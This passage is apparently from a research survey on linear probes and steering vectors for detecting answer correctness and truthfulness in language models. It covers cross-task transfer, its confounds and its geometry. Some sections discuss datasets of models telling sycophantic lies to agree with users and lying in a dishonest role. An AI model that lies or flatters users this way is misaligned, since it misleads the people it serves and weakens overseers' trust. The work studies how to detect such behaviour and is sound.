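Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read their probes before the model answered, so the wording of the answer could not affect the results. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A direction fitted on trivia predicted correctness on other tasks with an AUROC that varied by model: 0.73 to 0.88 for identifying a city's country, 0.68 to 0.83 for the birth years of notable people, and 0.59 to 0.77 for Olympic medals.

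For comparison, another classifier used only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model. On trivia, this text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models. On cities it scored only 0.66 to 0.71, and on one-step sums 0.34 to 0.53, well below the probe in every model. The probe therefore carried something from trivia to cities and sums that the text classifier did not pick up.

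The failure on GSM8K word problems may be partly due to a weak signal on GSM8K itself. Classifiers fitted on GSM8K labelled only 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, against 50% for those fitted on trivia. A weak signal does not seem to be the whole cause, because in DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B the trivia direction did better on the medals dataset than on GSM8K (AUROC 0.64 against 0.55), even though the medals dataset had a weaker signal of its own (64% against 66%). Too little data is not a cause, because adding trivia questions never moved the GSM8K score far from chance.

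The trivia direction's failure on word problems is also partly due to the choice of layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the layer that worked best for trivia, which was layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The direction scored 0.50 on GSM8K word problems and 0.84 on sums at that layer, compared with 0.63 and 0.98 at layer 32. Choosing the best layer for each dataset raised the GSM8K scores to between 0.55 and 0.68 across the six models, though picking the best of many layers inflates such scores a little.

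The study also fitted a direction on each of the other datasets. The directions for cities and notable people were similar to each other and to the one for trivia, while most other pairs were close to orthogonal. The trivia direction transferred best overall, probably because the trivia questions are so varied. Llama 3.3 70B showed good transfer between more pairs of datasets than any other model, which suggests that larger models may have a more general signal. However, it was the only model of its size in the study, and the other three main studies used no model above 8 billion parameters, so these results are not enough to tell whether the trend is real.

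### How stable the factual group is

The factual group depends on the model. When Kazei moved probes among three sets of factual questions, they kept most of their advantage only in Llama 3.2 3B. Model size does not seem to be the reason, because a larger Qwen model behaved much like the smaller one. Kazei points to a difference in training. Meta's report on the Llama 3 models describes a stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it would answer confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If that is the cause, the group may reflect how a developer trained the model to respond when it doesn't know the answer, rather than how the model stores or retrieves facts.

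The group also depends on how researchers build the probe. The true-or-false token in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* is meant to remove cues such as answer length. The probe has to predict whether the added word is right, and right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so neither the answer alone nor the word alone helps. Small neural networks trained this way on TriviaQA reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, a collection of questions about obscure people and things. In five of six cases, they transferred better than similar networks trained with ordinary correctness labels. The two kinds of network also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

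In Gemma 2 2B, logistic regression with the same balanced labels found no significant transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA, while the neural network reached 0.65. The researchers then restricted the network to the main directions of variation in the trivia activations. With 64 of the 2,304 directions, it kept 95% of its advantage over guessing on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA. With 16, it had no significant advantage on PopQA. A matrix of linear probes can therefore miss a link between two tasks if the signal they share is spread over many directions.

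### Twenty-five reasoning tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas built a much larger matrix, using the rescue label instead of a correctness label. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, 587 of the 600 transfers between tasks were above chance. Some were only just above it, so the average is more useful than the count. The mean transfer score was 0.66 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for probes on their own tasks. In Llama, 581 transfers also beat the position-only control probes, as did 587 in Qwen.

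Probes transferred better between tasks of the same reasoning type than between tasks of different types, both in Llama (0.71 against 0.65) and in Qwen (0.67 against 0.62). In Llama, a probe from a task of the same type kept about 62% of the advantage over guessing that a task's own probe has, and a probe from a different type kept about 44%. Most of the transfer therefore occurred even between tasks of different types.

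Some of the advantage of sharing a type could come from the 12 transfers between different sizes of the same puzzle. If those transfers did as well as the puzzles' own probes, which average 0.80 in Llama and 0.81 in Qwen, the other 80 transfers within types would average 0.70 and 0.65. The advantage would then shrink from 0.06 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.05 to 0.03 in Qwen.

Arithmetic was the clearest group in Llama. Classifiers trained on arithmetic scored 0.55 to 0.60 on other task types, and those trained on other types scored 0.55 to 0.63 on arithmetic, while transfer among the other five types reached 0.62 to 0.75. Classifiers from the three arithmetic tasks transferred worst overall, but they worked better on each other's tasks than on any other type. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that arithmetic is harder and needs computation in several steps.

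In Qwen, too, probes transferred poorly between arithmetic and the other task types. Probes from every type, including the group's own, also scored only 0.52 to 0.57 on the group that Mehrafarin and Konstas label causal, commonsense and knowledge. Three of the group's four tasks have yes-or-no or true-or-false answers, and for one of these, even the probe trained on the task itself scored close to chance. The tasks under this label therefore do not form a visible group in Qwen.

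### Separate signals or a shared one

The results fit two explanations. A model might have a separate signal for each skill, as Orgad and colleagues propose, or one weak signal that most tasks share, with some additional similarity between related tasks.

The studies seem to disagree more than they do because they use different reference points. On TriviaQA, for example, the dataset's own probe scores 0.85 in the instruction-trained Mistral 7B, and the output baseline scores 0.75. If a probe from another task scored 0.70, Mehrafarin and Konstas would report it as 0.20 above chance, Orgad and colleagues as 0.05 below the baseline, and Azizian and colleagues as 0.15 below TriviaQA's own probe.

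Low cosines and widespread transfer are compatible as well. Consider an idealised case in which the noise follows a bell curve and is equally large in every direction, and each probe points along the difference between its task's class means. If the angle between two probes is θ, then

z(transfer score) = cos θ × z(target's own score)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For Llama's own-task average of 0.84, z is 0.99. For transfer between different types it is z(0.65) = 0.39, and for transfer within a type z(0.71) = 0.55. The implied cosines are 0.39/0.99 = 0.39 and 0.55/0.99 = 0.56. Real activations are messier than this, so the figures are only a guide. But a cosine of 0.39 would count as nearly orthogonal for Azizian and colleagues, and in this case it is enough to produce a transfer score of 0.65.

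We can't tell which interpretation is right from the matrix of Orgad and colleagues, because their scoring rule inflates weak transfer and their baseline may remove a shared signal. They noticed that correctness was easiest to read at the same places in the text on nearly every dataset, which suggests that part of the process is the same across all of them.

The matrix of Mehrafarin and Konstas supports a shared signal, since separate signals would leave most transfers between types close to 0.5. Their label limits how far this result extends. An activation that rescues an answer probably contains the answer, or most of it, in a form the model can use. "The answer is ready" is a different property from "the answer is right", and it might look similar in a logic puzzle and a grammar question even if the model solved them in unrelated ways.

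For ordinary correctness labels, some pairs of tasks seem to share very little. One example is the trivia direction applied to word problems. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* reports another, from probes that predicted whether the model could correct its answer. Among the cases where the model did change its answer, transfer between trivia and MNLI was 0.60 one way and 0.47 the other, and the probes were almost orthogonal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general and specific directions exist side by side, which would allow for both results.

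The 25 reasoning tasks are better described as sharing a weak signal, with modest grouping. More generally, the evidence supports a correctness signal that extends across many factual questions and some simple sums, but not one that covers every task. Question difficulty, prompt wording, or other factors could produce such a signal without a shared mechanism.

### Which groups recur

The factual group has the most support. It appears in the matrices of Orgad and colleagues, Azizian and colleagues, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, and in at least one of Kazei's models. But all of these studies use TriviaQA, so they are not fully independent. They are stronger evidence that other factual datasets tend to resemble TriviaQA than that those datasets resemble each other.

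Three studies also found a gap between multi-step maths and other tasks, and all of them used GSM8K (Azizian and colleagues; Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues; Mehrafarin and Konstas). The gap does not apply to all mathematics, since the trivia direction works on one-step sums and Orgad and colleagues found a link from trivia to their maths dataset.

There is less evidence that maths tasks form a group of their own. Mehrafarin and Konstas found better transfer among their three arithmetic tasks than between these and other types of task. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses probes to decide when a model should give up on a problem. A probe fitted on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench, a set of much harder competition problems, as a probe fitted on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly weaker. Neither result shows which property of maths problems the probes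 respond to, but the second shows that probes can transfer despite a large difference in difficulty.

Only Orgad and colleagues found the common-sense group, and they found it on the datasets where their baseline was weakest. The evidence that biology is isolated comes only from Azizian and colleagues, who had a single biology dataset, BioASQ, so the cause could be the subject or something specific to that dataset. Only Mehrafarin and Konstas found distinctions among logical, temporal, spatial and linguistic tasks, and in Llama, classifiers transferred between these types almost as well as within them.

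## Why a classifier carries over to one task and fails on another

Probes can transfer poorly between two tasks that share a signal if each task's probe relies mainly on something else. Probes can also transfer well only because the two tasks' questions have similar wording, difficulty or format.

### General and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* studies this problem in detail, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional and ethical. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote all but the ethical ones. It made the false versions in several ways, so that no single word such as "not" would reveal which statements were false.

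Two further datasets contain lies. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and maths, then asked again with a profile of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The matching honest case had the same question and profile, but the user favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. In the second dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements break that role, so the researchers counted them as the lies.

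Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five types of truth also worked well on each other's statements (the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements), but they scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on the dishonest-person dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types. The reversed labels explain part of this low score, because a probe that detected literal truth in that dataset would score close to 0 on the five types. But if they explained all of it, the probes for the five types would also have scored close to 0 on the dishonest-person dataset, not 0.55.

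A single probe fitted on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe fitted on any one dataset. One direction can therefore separate the labels in every dataset, even though most probes fail on the lies.

A probe can transfer poorly between two tasks even when they share a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an activation has three numbers with independent noise of the same size. On both task A and task B, the first number averages one standard deviation higher for right answers. The second averages four standard deviations higher on A only, and the third four higher on B only. The best probe for A has weights (1, 4, 0), so it depends almost entirely on the second number. That number is just noise on B, so the probe's AUROC there is only 0.57, although the first number alone would give 0.76 on either task.

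A joint probe that works on every task may be little more than a sum of separate signals, as the researchers acknowledge. In the same case, adding the probes for A and B gives weights of (2, 4, 4), which score 0.98 on each task. Setting the shared number's weight to zero gives (0, 4, 4), and the score is still 0.98.

They looked for both kinds of direction by erasing information from the activations. In one experiment, they fitted a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from every activation, fitted another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about insider trading, and the next few also did well on every dataset. They then removed these directions, along with others that only some datasets shared, and fitted new probes on each dataset separately. Most of the new probes did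 well on their own dataset and were near chance on the others.

General and specific directions can therefore exist in the same activations, but what they represent is less certain. The general directions could still be sums of specific ones, and a direction specific to fictional statements could reflect how Gemini writes false claims about fiction.

In another experiment, the researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to tell true from false for one type of statement, then refitted the probes. Probes for the other types still classified their own statements almost perfectly, but transfer between those types failed for some pairs and not others. This suggests that different groups of types share different directions, since erasing a single direction used by all types would have ruined every probe, and if the types shared nothing, the other transfers would have been unaffected.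 When the researchers fitted a simple model to these results, most of the signal came from directions shared by three to six datasets.

The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B along general and specific directions while it chose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. Specific directions increased the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced it by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test put the general direction at somewhat of a disadvantage because the researchers had derived it partly from sycophantic lies, which have little to do with plain factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more. Still, the result shows that the direction that best detects truth across datasets may be a poor choice for steering.

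### What the angle between two probes explains

Azizian and colleagues compared probes by the ordinary cosine between their weights. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes account of how much the activations vary in each direction. For probes with weights u and v, it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the target task's test activations, which contains the variance of each number in the activation and the covariance of each pair. If the numbers were uncorrelated and all had the same variance, the formula would reduce to the ordinary cosine.

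The quantity uᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are the variances of those scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores.

The correlation between two probes' scores can be very different from the ordinary cosine between their weights. For example, if each activation has two numbers, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8. But if the second number's standard deviation is one hundredth of the first number's, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.998, because the second number hardly varies.

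Real activations have a similar imbalance. Each activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, but the researchers estimate that fewer than 100 dimensions account for most of the variation in their data. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, even for definitional and empirical statements, between which classifiers transferred almost perfectly. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence of separate signals.

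Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. The higher figure follows almost entirely from the definitions, so it is not strong evidence that geometry explains transfer.

To see why, let δ be the average activation of the target task's positive examples minus the average of its negative ones. The class separation of a probe w is the gap between its average scores for the two classes, measured in standard deviations of all its scores:

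D(w) = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

The linear probe with the largest separation on the target task is v = Σ⁻¹δ, so δ = Σv. Substituting this into the formula for a probe u from another task gives

D(u) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu) = cos_Σ(u, v) × √(vᵀΣv) = cos_Σ(u, v) × D(v)

The source probe's separation equals the target probe's separation times the correlation between the two probes' scores. This is exact whenever the target probe, v, is the best linear probe for the test data.

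Getting from separation to AUROC takes one more assumption. If the two classes are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d = D/√(1 − D²/4)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and d is the gap between the classes in standard deviations of a single class. A target probe with an AUROC of 0.95 has a separation D of 1.52. A source probe whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it has half that separation, 0.76, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.72. (If Σ included only the variation within each class, a correlation of 0.5 would give 0.79.)

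AUROC rises almost linearly with correlation, from 0.50 at a correlation of 0 to 0.61 at 0.25, 0.72 at 0.5, 0.84 at 0.75 and 0.95 at 1. Every probe in the study scored above 0.95 on its own dataset, so the results for all pairs should lie near a similar line.

The researchers found the same relationship in artificial data that involved no language model, with R² between 0.957 and 0.999. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives a theory of the relationship and reports that the theory fits real probes in eight combinations of model, layer and subject. The relationship stayed linear even in data designed to violate the assumption that values follow bell curves.

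The R² of 0.98 therefore largely duplicates the information in the transfer matrix and is not independent evidence about mechanisms. For example, two probes that both detect answer length will have correlated scores and may transfer. Computing the measure also requires the target task's own probe, so it doesn't save any labelling.

Two tasks can also share model components even when a classifier transfers poorly between them. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the probe directions for sycophancy and lying were nearly orthogonal. But when the researchers ranked attention heads by how much they contributed to each direction, the top heads overlapped by 40% to 87% across twelve models. The ranking alone doesn't prove that the model needs these heads for either behaviour, but it shows that nearly orthogonal probes can draw on the same components.

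### Difficulty and prompt wording

Tasks of similar difficulty may group together even when they have nothing else in common. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* describes an experiment that varied difficulty within each subject. Six tasks were about which country a city is in. The easiest used single facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and harder ones involved negation, two facts at once, or counting how many cities on a list are in a given country. Three arithmetic tasks used equations with one, two or three operations.

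In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks. It did much worse on two-operation equations and worse still on three-operation equations. The probe therefore carried over better to geography than to harder arithmetic, and a map made from these scores would place "37 + 15 = 52" closer to "Paris is in France" than to "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". Similarly, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their trivia direction worked on short sums but not on word problems.

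The city tasks showed a similar boundary. A model can check a claim about how many of two cities are in France by looking up each one, without keeping a count. A probe fitted on such claims scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe fitted on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the longer lists had a readable signal that the two-city probe missed. A probe can also score poorly because there is little signal to read. With one of the prompts, even the probe fitted on the three-operation task itself scored only 0.59.

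Harder statements are also longer, but one result counts against length as the real cause. The counting task's own probe scored lower as soon as the list had three cities, then its score hardly changed as the list grew to five. If length were the cause, the score should have kept falling.

To control for difficulty, researchers can give every subject easy and hard tasks, and match difficulty across subjects by the number of steps or by how often the model is right. If hard arithmetic then groups with hard geography rather than with easy arithmetic, the map shows difficulty, not subject. Researchers can also test whether subject matters at a fixed difficulty by shuffling the subject labels only among tasks of similar difficulty.

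The prompt can also change how well a probe transfers. The researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes fitted on two-operation equations transferred weakly to the simple city tasks without this prompt but scored 0.96 with it. On the simple city tasks, probes fitted with the prompt were nearly orthogonal to those fitted without it. At some layers, probes fitted without the prompt also lost much of their accuracy when it was added, which is more convincing evidence because ordinary cosines can mislead.

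Several control prompts narrowed down the cause:

- Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference.
- Replacing the question with the nonsense words "Green table running bright" changed the directions less, and transfer remained similar to transfer without a prompt.
- Keeping the question but leaving out "Answer" produced directions close to those without a prompt.

The effect therefore seems to depend on both the question and the cue to answer, perhaps because together they make the model start judging the statement. A transfer matrix should use the same instructions for every task. Researchers can then rebuild it with several prompts, including a nonsense one of the same length, and trust only the groups that appear each time.

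### Reversed directions

A probe that scores well below 0.5 on a new task has found something that both tasks contain but that goes with the opposite label in each. In *The Confidence Manifold*, for example, a TruthfulQA probe scores 0.18 on HaluEval. The paper reports an ordinary cosine of only 0.08 in absolute value between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions and concludes that the signal is present but "pointed elsewhere".

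Near-orthogonality doesn't explain the score of 0.18, however, because two unrelated directions would give a score near 0.5. Since HaluEval's own probes scored 0.99, the derivation above implies a correlation of about −0.64 between the two probes' scores, so the scores tended to move in opposite directions.

The cause of the reversal is unknown. The researchers checked for some surface features on TruthfulQA, where answers come as pairs of a common misconception and its correction. A probe that used only length scored 0.54, and the ordinary probe still scored 0.926 on new paraphrases of the answers. But HaluEval examples consist of a question, a passage and an answer, so style or length could be associated with correctness there in a way that it isn't in TruthfulQA. Running the same checks on both datasets would help settle this.

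The cause is clearer for negated statements. A probe that detects only whether a city and a country belong together will be right about "Paris is in France" and wrong about "Paris is not in France". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse became dominant.

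Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suggest that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They fitted probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B.

Counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success and using a single layer for each model both weaken this result. For Llama 3.1 8B, that layer was layer 12, where the two kinds of direction are about equally strong, so a later layer might have given better transfer. The choice of layer could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of capability.

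Researchers can control for reversals by training on both the positive and negated versions of every statement, testing each version separately, and repeating the test at several layers.

### Answer format and the mix of labels

The sycophancy result in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* may depend partly on format. The statements about truth are full sentences, while in the sycophancy data the model answers with a letter, and the answer's content appears only in the question. The questions are also longer and harder. A fair test would use the same multiple-choice questions without the user's opinion. If the probes failed there too, sycophancy would not be the cause of the failure.

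*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) controls the wording more strictly. In its sycophancy dataset, the user states a fact or a falsehood in one of ten formats, and the assistant gives the same reply in both cases, such as "Yes, that's right," so the wording of the reply doesn't reveal the label. But the label then depends only on whether the user's claim is true, so a probe that detects the truth of that claim could do well without detecting anything specific to sycophancy.

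The other common shortcut is for a probe to detect agreement rather than sycophancy. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with its negative examples, 29% of which show the assistant agreeing with a user who is right. A probe that has learned only to detect agreement will misclassify these as sycophancy.

A probe's AUROC can also depend on the kinds of wrong answers in a dataset. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, the models often asked for clarification on PopQA's obscure questions, and the scoring program counted these requests as wrong answers. Such requests were much rarer in TriviaQA.

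Differences in the types of response each task produces may have affected the transfer scores. In Qwen 2.5 3B, a difference-of-means probe scored only 0.54 on trivia validation data but 0.67 on PopQA, where it beat every other probe. A probe that works better on a new task than on the one it was trained on may be detecting a type of response that is more common in the new task. To check this, researchers can count refusals, requests for clarification and substantive errors separately, then use the same mix for every task.

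The same study shows how to remove another shortcut. Ordinary correctness datasets have one answer per question, so a probe can do well just by recognising hard questions. The researchers instead sampled 32 answers to each trivia question, which often included both right and wrong ones. A probe can't use the question's difficulty to tell these apart, because they all answer the same question.

### Post-training

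Post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant that follows instructions, can change which tasks appear related. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes for four of the five types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions.

Classifiers transferred better in the base models on the same kind of multiple-choice questions, so format is unlikely to be the whole reason they failed in the post-trained models. The researchers suggest that post-training makes a model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence for this is weaker in Qwen models, where the change appeared only with a stronger penalty on the classifier's weights.

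The control is to build the matrix for a model before and after post-training, using the same layers and prompts. A group that appears only after post-training probably reflects how the developer taught the model to respond. This comparison could test Kazei's suggestion that refusal training produced the factual group in Llama 3.2 3B.

### Control tasks for probes

Some controls test whether the probe itself is too powerful. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a method for studies of grammar. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting measure:

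selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe is 95% accurate on parts of speech and 70% accurate on random labels, its selectivity is 25 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task can be unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorising words is the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe, so subtracting it can remove part of what the researcher wants to measure.

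A related check is to probe a model with random weights. When Bao and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, their probes' AUROCs on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The original probes must have used something the model learned in training, though it may not have been whether the statements were true.

Memorisation is a smaller concern for transfer, because memorised labels don't help on a new task. A confound shared by both tasks is a greater risk, and researchers can adapt the control task to test for it. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for position in the reasoning, using a control that gave every activation at the same position the same random label. They also used the shuffled-label control described earlier, which the real probes beat by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen.

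The same method can test other confounds, such as difficulty. Researchers can shuffle the labels among questions of similar difficulty, fit a control probe to them and try it on other tasks. If it transfers as well as the real probe, difficulty is enough to explain the result. They could do the same for length or answer format, as long as each group contains both right and wrong answers.

### Training on many datasets

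If task-specific features hide a shared signal, training on more tasks should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). In Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe fitted on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. They then fitted probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds. Average accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when they asked the model whether the answer was right. In Mistral 7B, the best probe reached 77%.

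The variety of datasets mattered more than the amount of data. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

The toy case from earlier in this section shows why. Each task has its own strong signal of four standard deviations, and all tasks share a weak one of one standard deviation. Adding up probes from several tasks increases the weight on the shared signal with each task, while the weight on each specific signal stays the same. On a new task, one probe scores 0.57, a sum of six probes scores 0.64, and a sum of 41 probes scores 0.73. More examples from the same tasks would not change these scores.

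The way Liu and colleagues obtained wrong answers may explain some of the transfer between datasets. If a dataset had none, they usually asked GPT-4 to write convincing ones. A probe could then learn to recognise GPT-4's writing, which would help on any other dataset made the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because a difference-of-means probe had 71% to 83% accuracy on three test datasets that come with their own wrong options (SciQ, Story Cloze and COPA). But on SciQ and COPA, one of the simpler baselines did about as well.

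Joint training also helped in *The Confidence Manifold*. Training the classifier on several datasets instead of TruthfulQA alone raised the average AUROC on new datasets from 0.39 to 0.81 in Mistral 7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 in Qwen2 7B. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. They were the smallest models in the comparison and the only ones without instruction training, so either difference could be the reason.

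*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, from November 2026, takes the opposite approach and trains only on TriviaQA, using the balanced true-or-false labels described earlier. In Llama 3.2 3B, neural-network probes trained on these labels did worse on trivia than those trained on ordinary labels (0.69 against 0.75) but better on both new datasets. This would be expected if the ordinary probes were using shortcuts that work only on trivia.

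The balanced labels don't remove every shortcut for a neural network probe, which could detect a surface feature of the answer, such as its length, and combine it with the added word. It might learn that long answers followed by "True" and short answers followed by "False" are usually positive examples. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. A linear probe can't combine two separate features like this, so its results are more trustworthy. In Llama 3.2 3B, the best linear probe scored 0.61 on trivia, 0.63 on HaluEval and 0.66 on PopQA. The signal is weak, but it carries over to HaluEval and PopQA without loss.

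These results seem to contradict Azizian and colleagues, who found that probes trained on a mixture of six datasets did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that seventh dataset. Part of the disagreement is about the standard for success. Liu and colleagues' joint probe also fell well short of what was possible with data from the target, since the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 69% to 79% when they added the target datasets to the training data.

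Both studies in which joint training worked well also used supplied answers, while Azizian and colleagues used answers that the model had written itself. Wrong answers from a dataset or another model may share features that a model's own mistakes lack. It is therefore still unclear whether joint training can repair transfer for a model's own answers. To test this directly, researchers could sample both right and wrong answers from the model for each question across dozens of varied tasks, then fit probes on those answers, leaving out one kind of task at a time.

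## Steering vectors moved between tasks

A steering matrix shows how a vector extracted on one task changes a model's behaviour on another. It comes closer to testing a mechanism than a matrix of probes does, because a vector only has an effect if later layers respond to it. But the raw scores can make two tasks look like they share a skill when the vector helps on almost every task, or when almost any vector changes the model's behaviour on the second task.

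### Building the matrix

Researchers fill the entry for row A and column B by extracting a steering vector on task A, usually as a difference of class means, and adding it to the model's activations while the model does task B. They also run the same questions without steering, to measure the vector's effect, and with random vectors of the same length, to measure how much any vector of that length would change the result. Suppose the vector from A lowers accuracy on B by 5 points, and random vectors lower it by 8 on average. The direction of the vector from A then helps on B, but not enough to offset the harm from adding a vector of that length.

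The vectors should all have the same length and act at the same layer and tokens, and researchers should choose the steering strength using questions that they leave out of the final scores. If the model is right only 2% of the time on a task, its accuracy can fall by at most 2 percentage points. Measuring changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, reduces this problem.

As with probes, researchers can divide a transferred vector's effect by the effect of the target's own vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, call this ratio relative steerability:

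relative steerability = (effect of A's vector on B)/(effect of B's own vector on B)

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a similar ratio, called recovery, for vectors moved between writing and image generation. It compares each vector over the range of strengths the setting tolerates, rather than at one fixed strength. These ratios become unstable when the target's own vector has little effect, so Tan and colleagues left out cases where that effect fell below a threshold.

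### Source, target and pair effects

Each entry in the matrix is a sum of four parts:

change(A → B) = average + source(A) + target(B) + pair(A, B)

The source effect is how much more A's vector affects tasks in general than other vectors do. A vector that makes the model write out more steps might have a large source effect. The target effect is how much more vectors in general affect task B than other tasks. The pair effect is what remains after accounting for both, and only the pair effect is evidence of which tasks share a skill.

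In this invented example, each entry is the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with no steering. Random vectors have no effect on average.

| Vector from | Trivia | Fact lookup | Arithmetic | Word problems | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | – | 9 | 8 | 14 | +2 |
| Fact lookup | 4 | – | 5 | 11 | −1 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 4 | – | 15 | 0 |
| Word problems | 1 | 3 | 8 | – | −1 |
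| Target effect | −4 | −2 | 0 | +6 | (average: 7) |

Every vector improves word problems a lot, so the trivia vector's larger gain there (14 points, compared with 9 on fact lookup) doesn't show that trivia is closer to word problems. The average (7), the source effect of trivia (+2) and the target effect of word problems (+6) add up to 15, so the pair effect is −1. The fact lookup vector adds only 4 points on trivia, but the average (7), the source effect of fact lookup (−1) and the target effect of trivia (−4) add up to 2, so the pair effect is +2. Every pair within facts or within mathematics has a pair effect of +2, and every other pair has −1. Pair effects account for only about a tenth of the variation in the table.

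The source and target effects come from a least-squares fit, which makes the residuals in each row and column sum to zero. The fit should exclude the diagonal because a vector's success on its own task is not evidence of sharing between tasks. With the diagonal missing, simple row and column averages would be slightly wrong.

The fit assumes that effects add up. If one task responds twice as strongly as another, the differences between vectors may also double, and the extra differences would appear as pair effects. Dividing each column by the effect of the target's own vector helps correct for this. Sampling noise also ends up in the pair effects, so researchers should estimate them separately on two halves of the questions and check that the estimates agree. A skill that all the tasks share to the same degree will raise the average but won't appear in the pair effects.

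### Which tasks respond to steering

Tan and colleagues extracted vectors for 40 datasets, most about personality traits and opinions, in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the trait. They added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and defined steerability as the slope of the line relating strength to the model's preference for the answer that showed the trait.

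Steerability varied greatly between datasets, but the two models largely agreed on which datasets were steerable. The rank correlation between the models was 0.77, and 0.59 when the vectors were applied to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But they tested each vector on questions from the dataset it came from, so their design can't show whether a steerable dataset produces good vectors or has questions that are easy to influence.

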